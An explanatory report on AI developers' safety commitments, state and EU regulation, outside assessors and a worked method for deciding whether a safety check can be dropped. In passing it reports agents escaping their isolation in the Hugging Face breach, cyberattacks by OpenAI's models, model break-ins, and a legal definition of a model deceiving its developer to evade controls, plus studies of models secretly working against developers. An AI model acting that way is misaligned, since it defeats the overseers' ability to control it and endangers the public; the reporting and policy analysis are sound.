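In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

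OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up testing without making it worse, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. But it helps mostly with dangers that somebody has already written a test for, and the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 were presumably ones that nobody had thought to look for. Four days after the article, OpenAI published its new framework, which emphasizes automated tests. The framework put in writing a practice OpenAI had already begun, as Anthropic had done when it extended its deadline.

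Developers have also published system cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a brief model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, so calling it experimental didn't reduce anyone's exposure to it. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

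OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Chemical plants have a similar exemption for a "replacement in kind". Such an exemption makes sense when a model adds no new danger, but the company that wants to skip the document also decides whether the model qualifies. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, more than a month after releasing the model. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had skipped its tests for dangerous abilities.

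A card published after the release still informs researchers and later customers, but it comes too late to help anyone object beforehand. Outsiders also can't tell whether staff finished the tests in time or wrote them up to fit a decision the developer had already made.

### Did the pause commitment distort Anthropic's judgement?

Karnofsky mainly objects that the old policy discouraged honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy would have required the company to slow down or pause alone, which could have badly damaged it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked such abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in, but he expected the pressure to grow.

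Events in November 2026 partly support Karnofsky. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing to investors in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Less than nine months after dropping the pause, Anthropic had made the kind of declaration that Karnofsky says the old policy discouraged.

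Another explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also reached a similar conclusion first, after examining the company's internal data. Five days before the filing, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

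Removing the penalty didn't guarantee a prompt assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic acknowledged it had not always immediately noticed when its progress sped up.

METR's work also counts in favour of version 3.0, which encouraged outside reviews of this kind. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's word for some of the most important evidence.

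Karnofsky's second complaint is that the old policy gave staff the wrong goals. To prepare for ASL-4, they could either pursue long shots that would probably waste their time or make ordinary improvements that could never meet the standard. He expected staff to achieve more with goals that were ambitious but achievable.

By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the unconventional security projects it had promised in its Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed another goal almost three months early, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme. This work is useful, and these early results suggest that the Roadmap helps Anthropic complete safety work. But Anthropic chose the goals and graded the results itself, and it may have finished early because the goal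 was too easy.

### Honesty, imitation and broken promises

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they valued the new reports on internal models.

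This argument works best if everyone understood the old promise to be weak. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic gave the impression of having bound itself. One critic who replied to his post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was bound, and that many had dismissed his warnings that it could never meet its higher security standards. If the critic is right, Anthropic was honest about the promise's weakness only after the promise had earned it trust that it might not otherwise have received.

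Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. The best test of this will be OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework, when it appears. But OpenAI's other proposals since the summer would add documentation and strengthen the conditions for training. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators access like that of its employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes both promises but says that neither company has delivered the full access. He also doubts that any specification for a Risk Report could prevent a careless developer from filling it with empty text.

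### Should Anthropic restore the commitment?

The Future of Life Institute has called on Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. The institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also criticised the company in November for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report.

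Karnofsky had argued in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. He thought a company that paused alone would look deluded and encourage its rivals. Both companies have since paused some of their training, and OpenAI has done so twice.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further and halted the general release of new advanced models, alongside the six-week delay to pretraining, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. It is using the delay to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its model weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so at least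 some investors did not think the pause was foolish.

These events weaken Karnofsky's prediction about how a pause would look, but they don't refute his view of policies. Most of the earlier pauses followed break-ins or escapes by the companies' own models, and all were short. OpenAI's pause of some Astra work in August is the nearest to a counterexample. The framework's Critical threshold was part of the reason for that pause, so a written commitment may have helped cause a real halt.

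The pauses also leave open whether Anthropic needs a commitment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, can point to sacrifices that no rule required. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz on thezvi, describes an exchange in which Amodei answered a critic with a list that included strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of Mythos. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, and he hopes to formalise its latest steps over time.

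The old commitment might have made a difference in November. Anthropic had taken its standard for dramatic acceleration from one of the old policy's higher thresholds. Under that policy, reaching the threshold would have required safeguards that Karnofsky thought the company could not build in time. Anthropic could have argued that the old threshold concerned what a model could already do, while the November finding was about future models, or it could have used its escape clause. Either way, it would have had to explain publicly why it was continuing. Under version 3.4, it could announce that it had met the threshold and continue working without breaking a commitment.

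Restoring the old wording would bring back the pressure Karnofsky described, because the people deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold would again stand to lose by saying yes. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by letting an outside body with access to its data, as METR had, decide when the threshold has been crossed. It could also replace the open-ended pause with a fixed delay and a published list of what it must finish before resuming. The six-week delay to its next training run already comes close to this, but Anthropic itself chose when to start the delay and can decide whether the work is done.

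## Which requirements can a developer not drop on its own decision?

A large AI developer in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model it releases, tell the state about the most serious incidents and describe its safety practices truthfully. If it offers its most capable models in the European Union, it must also assess and reduce the most serious risks they pose. None of these laws specifies who must approve a release or how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. A developer can therefore change most of its own sign-offs if it updates the published framework before changing the practice and explains why.

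### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

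Each of these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from internal use. The developer must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It chooses the thresholds and reviewers itself, and the act doesn't require a favourable review before release.

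The requirement to comply with this framework matters most for sign-offs. If a company's framework says a committee must approve each release, the company breaks the law by releasing a model without asking the committee. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for the largest developers, though the publicity could cost them more.

The company may still abolish the committee. After a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could work under a weaker rule for almost a month before the public heard about it. No official has to approve the change, and the act neither defines "material" nor sets a standard for the justification.

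Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could cut a long card to a few pages, but it can no longer publish the card weeks after releasing a frontier model, as Google and xAI did in 2025.

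A developer needs no transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. OpenAI would not have needed one for the internal model that played the main part in the Hugging Face breach. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

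Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and mostly covers incidents that have already killed or injured someone, or caused catastrophic harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

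The Hugging Face breach caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only as deception. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that bypassed their isolation had deceived anyone, so a company that did only what the act requires might never report a similar escape.

The act makes it riskier to drop a step quietly. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

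### New York and Illinois

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company can't avoid it by keeping its offices elsewhere.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought the RAISE Act close to California's law. The amended act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and gives companies the same 30 days to justify a material change. New York is stricter about incidents, requiring companies to report each one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

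A law that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audits don't start until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop the necessary expertise.

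| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The dates for the Illinois law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law's reporting times come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

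An auditor could check whether the approvals described in a framework took place. But if a company writes a weak framework and follows it, a compliance audit may find nothing wrong.

These state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress or a court could override all three. A developer that writes a report only because a state requires it could stop once the law no longer applies.

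### The European code and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning serious harms that could spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes in detail how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. But a company that abandoned it would still have to comply with the act another way.

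Under the Code, a developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified in its own framework. It gives its reasons in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the EU's AI Office should normally receive by the day of release. In the report, the developer must explain how it reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

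The developer has to update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a new ability, a new use or a near miss involving a similar model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this routine update if:

- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report
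- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model

A reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. To qualify as similarly safe, another model must not create any materially different way for serious harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no known feature that would materially raise the risk.

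The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify the result in writing to the AI Office. OpenAI faced no such requirement when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

The exemptions are reasonable, because a new report on an unchanged model would mostly repeat the old one. They also don't excuse a developer from updating its report after a near miss that undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

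OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the exemptions slightly more generously than the Code does. It lets OpenAI skip an update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, a qualifier the Code doesn't include, or if OpenAI *plans* to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI could still cancel that release. ITPro reported that it decided not to release its next Astra model because of safety worries.

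In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models are separate, so OpenAI and Anthropic get no extra time to write their Model Reports.

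### How OpenAI can lawfully change its framework

OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that California requires. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains most of its sign-offs, is separate.

If OpenAI wanted to abolish its Safety Advisory Group, the proposal could come from the group itself, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chiefs of information security and compliance, the general counsel or executive leadership. OpenAI's lawyers would then manage the process with the teams concerned. No law requires the group by name. Under the Code, however, companies should assign responsibility for monitoring how they manage risk, and the suggested choice is a senior executive who doesn't also run research or products.

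Abolishing the group would presumably be a material change, because the governance framework gives the group a role in judging residual risk. OpenAI would therefore present the change to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU Code. Both receive material changes "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require either to approve them. OpenAI would then have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons in a changelog. The Code also requires OpenAI to send the AI Office the complete new version of the framework within five business days of the company's final approval.

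OpenAI would also have to amend the Preparedness Framework, which publicly commits it to the group's role. The laws would require OpenAI to explain its decision, but not to keep the group.

OpenAI also assesses the governance framework at least once every 12 months, considering new laws, changes in its models and incidents at other companies. For the EU, it must look for any failures to follow the framework and plan how to correct them. If the assessors found a step that staff routinely skipped, the company could enforce it or openly remove it instead of leaving the framework inaccurate.

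California's "comply with" clause gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because the state could penalise the company for breaking any firm commitment in its governance framework. For example, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework contains firmer promises, but breaking one would not automatically violate the clause.

### The White House accord and the embedded assessors

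On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. A company could therefore drop it without breaking any law, though doing so could anger a government whose goodwill the company needs.

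Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a more specific promise on 12 September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's 16 November agreements with its four outside assessors cover only a first phase, and the company linked them to the White House accord. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge and feared that the company was retreating from it.

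Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will examine whether training rewarded this behaviour, whether tough tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

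OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

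Mowshowitz points out that, unlike employees, the assessors can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That omission is serious because an assessor could find that a monitor works well without learning that staff hadn't switched it on, which was the problem in July. The Illinois audits should cover compliance, but not until 2028.

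Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. The three may resent OpenAI, which apparently dismissed them over information they shared in an outside safety collaboration. But they worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, so they know what such an investigation needs.

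Dismissing these employees may make others cautious about talking to the assessors. California's act protects employees who report to officials or certain colleagues, but it doesn't list outside assessors as protected recipients of reports.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. According to Reuters, it was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Bonta accuses the company of violating the state's consumer protection law by misleading consumers about its efforts to test its models safely. He also accuses it of creating a public nuisance by endangering the public and disrupting local organisations. He wants the court to order OpenAI to obey the law, make its testing and development safe, and pay for its violations.

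Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

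OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the suit. It had earlier described the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident" and a "warning shot", and said it was strengthening its safeguards. In September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour openness even when it wasn't sure that an incident mattered. These statements and the framework don't answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people.

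OpenAI's own account gives Bonta some evidence that the breach was foreseeable, because staff saw agents escaping their isolation weeks earlier. But to show that the company misled consumers, he will need to identify what it told them about its testing and explain why that was misleading.

Neither Reuters nor the Los Angeles Times mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly and caps penalties. SB 53 leaves the state's other laws in place, so a company could file every document the act requires and still lose a consumer protection case.

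### When a public assurance creates liability

Suppose a developer states on its website that it monitors every test of its most dangerous models. A year later, managers exempt one group of tests to save computing power, and nobody edits the page. The statement was true when the company wrote it, but it now misleads anyone who relies on it.

Under SB 53, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The employee who wrote the page could probably use this defense, but it would be weak for a company that repeated the claim after its own managers had approved the exemption. Consumer protection law can also apply, as Bonta's suit shows, and investors can bring claims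 against a company that hides serious risks.

A voluntary promise can therefore acquire some legal force once a company tells the public it is keeping the promise. No statute requires OpenAI to have a Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI could face a claim if it said it followed the framework when it didn't. Before dropping a requirement, a developer should find and correct every public description of it, including those in system cards and sales material.

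A company can also reduce its legal risk by saying less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, but publishing much of the most useful detail about their safety practices is still voluntary. If Bonta wins, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less of that detail.

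## How can an organisation test whether a requirement can be dropped?

Developers can lawfully drop most of their own sign-offs, but the law gives no guidance on which are safe to drop. Useful advice comes from several unrelated sources. In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton argued that reformers should find out what a thing is for before they get rid of it. *Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) proposed a way for organisations to keep their safety rules under review. Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines have learned how to relax requirements in stages.

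The eight steps in the table combine this advice with a simple rule from medical statistics. None of the sources sets out all eight, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow them make better decisions.

| Step | Main source |
|---|---|
| Find out where the rule came from | Chesterton; Trevor Kletz |
| State the failure it is meant to prevent | Chesterton |
| Ask whether that hazard still exists | Chesterton; Hale and Borys |
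| Find out what else would catch the failure | Nuclear regulators' work on common-cause failure |
| Examine what the rule has caught | Hale and Borys; medical statistics |
| Try removing it on a small, reversible scale | The staged relaxation of limits on twin-engine aircraft |
| Decide in advance which signs will restore it | The NRC's guide to licence changes |
| Give the decision to someone outside the team that gains time | The practice of drug and nuclear regulators |

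Hale and Borys reviewed research going back to 1986, but their framework still needed testing in the field, and they had not yet shown that it worked. They had little to build on; ten years earlier, Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) had noted how little had been written about managing safety rules and keeping them appropriate.

All eight steps take time, so a company has to choose which rules to test first. HSE's *Human factors*, guidance from the British workplace regulator, advises managers looking for broken rules to concentrate on those that would be most dangerous to break. A company looking for rules to drop should instead start with those whose failure it could easily correct.

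To illustrate the steps, suppose an AI developer requires that, before each large training run, an engineer from another team review the code that prepares the training data. Each review takes 20 staff hours. If faulty code gets through, the training team loses about 5,000 hours repeating the work. Engineers have carried out 60 reviews in three years without finding a serious fault, and the training team wants to drop the requirement.

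### What is the rule for?

*Chesterton's fence* is the principle that people should know why something exists before they decide whether to remove it. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he doesn't see its use. A more intelligent reformer refuses for that very reason, but says he may allow it once the other can explain the fence's use. Somebody must have had a reason for building the fence, and people can't judge whether it was a good reason until they know what it was.

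Chesterton was defending the traditional family, not safety procedures, and he did not think people should keep everything they inherit. Someone who knows what a rule was for can properly remove it if they conclude that its purpose was bad, that the purpose has since become bad, or that the rule no longer serves it.

Staff can look for a rule's origin in incident reports and old versions of the policy, and they can ask former colleagues. The search is much easier if the company wrote the reason into the procedure, as Kletz recommended. *Safety regulation*, by Hale, Borys and Adams, similarly includes storing rules in "organizational memory" among the nine steps of its framework. At the invented developer, staff learn that managers introduced the review after a script scrambled part of the training data and nobody noticed for a month.

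A company can sometimes drop a rule even when nobody can find the reason for it. Keeping every such rule for ever, as a strict reading of Chesterton would require, would reward bad record-keeping. A sensible company would limit the search, then ask the people who do the work what could go wrong without the rule. It can go on to a trial if the worst plausible outcome is a wasted week, but if people could die, it should keep the rule until somebody understands it.

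The company should describe the failure precisely enough to test for it. "The review stops scrambled data from reaching a training run" can be tested, but "the review improves quality" is too vague. The company should also look for uses the check has acquired beyond its original purpose. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, an inspection meant to find cracks could also have revealed corrosion. The invented developer's reviewers might notice that questions from its safety tests have slipped into the training data, which could let a model do well on those tests without being safe. The training team may not know about this benefit if only the safety testers rely on it.

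Next, staff should find out whether the hazard still exists. If the company has replaced the old script with software that can't scramble data, much of the original reason for the review is gone. But if engineers are just making fewer mistakes, the review may be the cause.

The company may also find that it needs to keep the rule's purpose but not its present form. Hale, Borys and Adams distinguish rules that set a goal, rules that require a process for managing risk, and rules that prescribe an exact action. The last kind needs the most exceptions. The company could replace its compulsory 20-hour review with a goal, such as "no unchecked data enters a training run", and let the team choose how to meet it.

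This gives experts more freedom but makes compliance harder to check. Hale and colleagues wrote their paper for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre that had commissioned work on the burden of regulation. They admit that few studies compare the costs and benefits of different kinds of rule. One study they cite found that flexible environmental rules helped the productivity of electricity companies and inflexible ones reduced it, but that finding is not evidence about safety.

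### Would another check catch the same failure?

The training team points out that automated tests also check for corrupted data. The review adds more if the reviewers tend to catch faults that the tests miss.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults (10% of 10%) get past both, or 10 out of 1,000. If the company removes either check, 100 out of 1,000 get through.

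Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause that makes both checks miss the same faults. Those faults are 5% of the total. The remaining misses are independent and overlap on about another 0.25% (5% of 5%), so slightly more than 50 faults in 1,000 get past both checks. If the company removes one check, 100 get through, about twice as many.

Removing an overlapping check therefore does less damage, but only because the two checks together gave much less protection than the company believed. If it had assumed the checks failed independently, it would have expected 10 faults to get through when about 50 actually did. Engineers call this way of splitting failures into shared and independent ones the *beta-factor model*, one of several in Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

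The same arithmetic helps a company choose which check to remove. Suppose it adds a third check that also misses 10% of faults, but for reasons unrelated to the other two. With all three in place, about 5 faults in 1,000 get through. Dropping one of the overlapping pair raises that to 10, while dropping the unrelated check raises it to about 50. A manager who compared only the checks' individual miss rates would overlook this difference, because all three rates are 10%.

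Engineers look for shared causes of failure by asking what the safeguards have in common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment because they have a high potential to fail for the same reason. Similarly, reviewers might miss the same problem if they read the same test report, fill in the same template or answer to the same manager. The same trick might also get past two AI monitors built on the same model. When the NRC assesses how serious a fault at a plant is, the greater chance of several components failing together often accounts for a substantial part of the result.

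A company can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by planting faults and recording which ones each check misses. If each check misses 10 out of 100 planted faults, about one fault should get past both by chance. If five get past both, the checks almost certainly share a weakness. The test covers only faults that someone has thought to plant, so it may understate the overlap for unfamiliar ones.

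Someone also needs to track which checks depend on each other. Otherwise the training team could drop its code review because automated tests exist, while the testing team cuts back those tests because a person reviews the code.

### Why "it has never caught anything" is weak evidence

The training team's best argument is that 60 reviews have found nothing serious. Surgeons make similar claims about new operations when they report no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that such a record doesn't mean the rate is zero. After *n* cases without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its probability is about 3/*n*, if *n* is more than 30.

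The formula estimates how high the rate could be without making the clean record very surprising. If each review has a probability *p* of finding a serious fault, the probability that *n* reviews in a row find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 60 reviews the answer is about 5%, so the review could catch a serious fault once in every 20 uses on average and still have a clean run of 60 almost one time in 20.

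Even this assumes that the reviewers are doing their job. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly people looked, how many cases they followed, and for how long. Reviewers who skim the code will also produce a clean record. The company can test for this by planting ten faults in code that the reviewers are about to check. If they find only two, their record is poor evidence that the code is sound. The review may then be close to worthless as it stands, but the company should probably improve or replace it rather than drop it, since nobody knows how many faults it has been missing.

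A rule can also prevent failures by making people more careful beforehand. An engineer who knows that a colleague from another team will read the code may test it more carefully and fix a serious fault before the review. The log then shows a clean review, even though the fault would have reached the training run if no review had been planned. California's workplace inspections may have worked partly this way.

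Engineers may take more care when they expect a review. To measure this effect, a company could choose at random which jobs will be reviewed, tell the engineers before they start, and compare the number of faults in the finished code of the two groups. If it made the draw after the engineers had submitted their work, they would prepare every job as though someone might read it, and the comparison would measure only what the reviewers catch.

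Records of rule-breaking also need careful interpretation. If staff regularly skip a step, the step may not fit their work, or they may be under pressure to finish. Hale, Borys and Adams want managers to find out which explanation applies before enforcing or redesigning the rule.

### Is the review worth its cost?

The 3/*n* bound lets the developer compare the review's cost with the losses it might prevent. Suppose the automated tests would miss 20% of the serious faults that the review would catch. After 60 clean reviews, the upper bound on the expected loss from skipping one review is:

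5% × 20% × 5,000 hours = 50 hours

The review takes 20 hours, so the clean record isn't long enough to show that it wastes time. After 150 clean reviews, the upper bound on the expected loss would equal the 20 hours the review takes. After 300, the upper bound on the catch rate falls to 1% and the upper bound on the expected loss to 10 hours. Even on this pessimistic assumption, the review would then take twice as much time as it saved by catching faults.

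The training team could fairly object that 50 hours is a worst case and the real figure is probably lower. But because that upper bound exceeds the time the review takes, the company can't tell from the clean record alone whether the review is worth keeping, and it needs other evidence.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend combining a clean record with whatever else people know. One simple way is to pool the record with the results of similar reviews. If other teams found four serious faults in 100 reviews, adding the company's 60 clean reviews gives a combined rate of four in 160, or 2.5%. The expected loss is then 25 hours, so the review saves more time than it takes. If the other teams found only one fault, the combined rate is about 0.6% and the expected loss is about 6 hours, which is less than the time the review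 takes. The same 60 clean reviews can support either decision because, as Winkler and colleagues found, the answer depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions when nothing has gone wrong yet. The company should therefore write down its assumptions, and why the other teams' work is comparable, before anyone sees which decision they support.

They also show how a cautious estimate of one risk can lead people to underestimate another. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the 3/*n* bound as the false positive rate gave a less than 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gave about 5%. A doctor who relied on the bound would have underestimated the chance that she was ill. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that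 a monitor has a high rate of false alarms and then taking a real alarm too lightly.

For ordinary losses, the bound works best as a first filter. When even the bound is well below the cost of the review, as it is after 300 clean reviews, the company has a strong case for a trial without the review. The company still has to consider deterrence, which the calculation leaves out.

### When the calculation fails

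The method does not work for catastrophic losses. If the loss in the example were 50 million hours, roughly a year's work for 25,000 people, instead of 5,000, the developer would need 1.5 million clean reviews to bring the bound on the expected loss down to 20 hours. A small error in the estimate that other checks miss 20% of faults would also change the result by more hours than the review could ever take.

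Measuring a catastrophe in staff hours is misleading because the people who die may be outside the company, while the company keeps the time it saved. Averages also make sense only for someone who can absorb the occasional bad result, and a company might not survive a catastrophe. A developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard against catastrophe needs evidence about how the failure would happen and what would stop it, as the engineers who studied nuclear leak tests had.

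The formula also assumes that every review has the same chance of finding something, which is rarely true for AI models. A clean review of last year's model is weak evidence about a new one with different abilities. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the formula to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The developer could likewise count only reviews of models similar to the current one. If 20 of its 60 reviews qualify, the upper bound on the catch rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and the bound on the expected loss rises from 50 hours to about 140.

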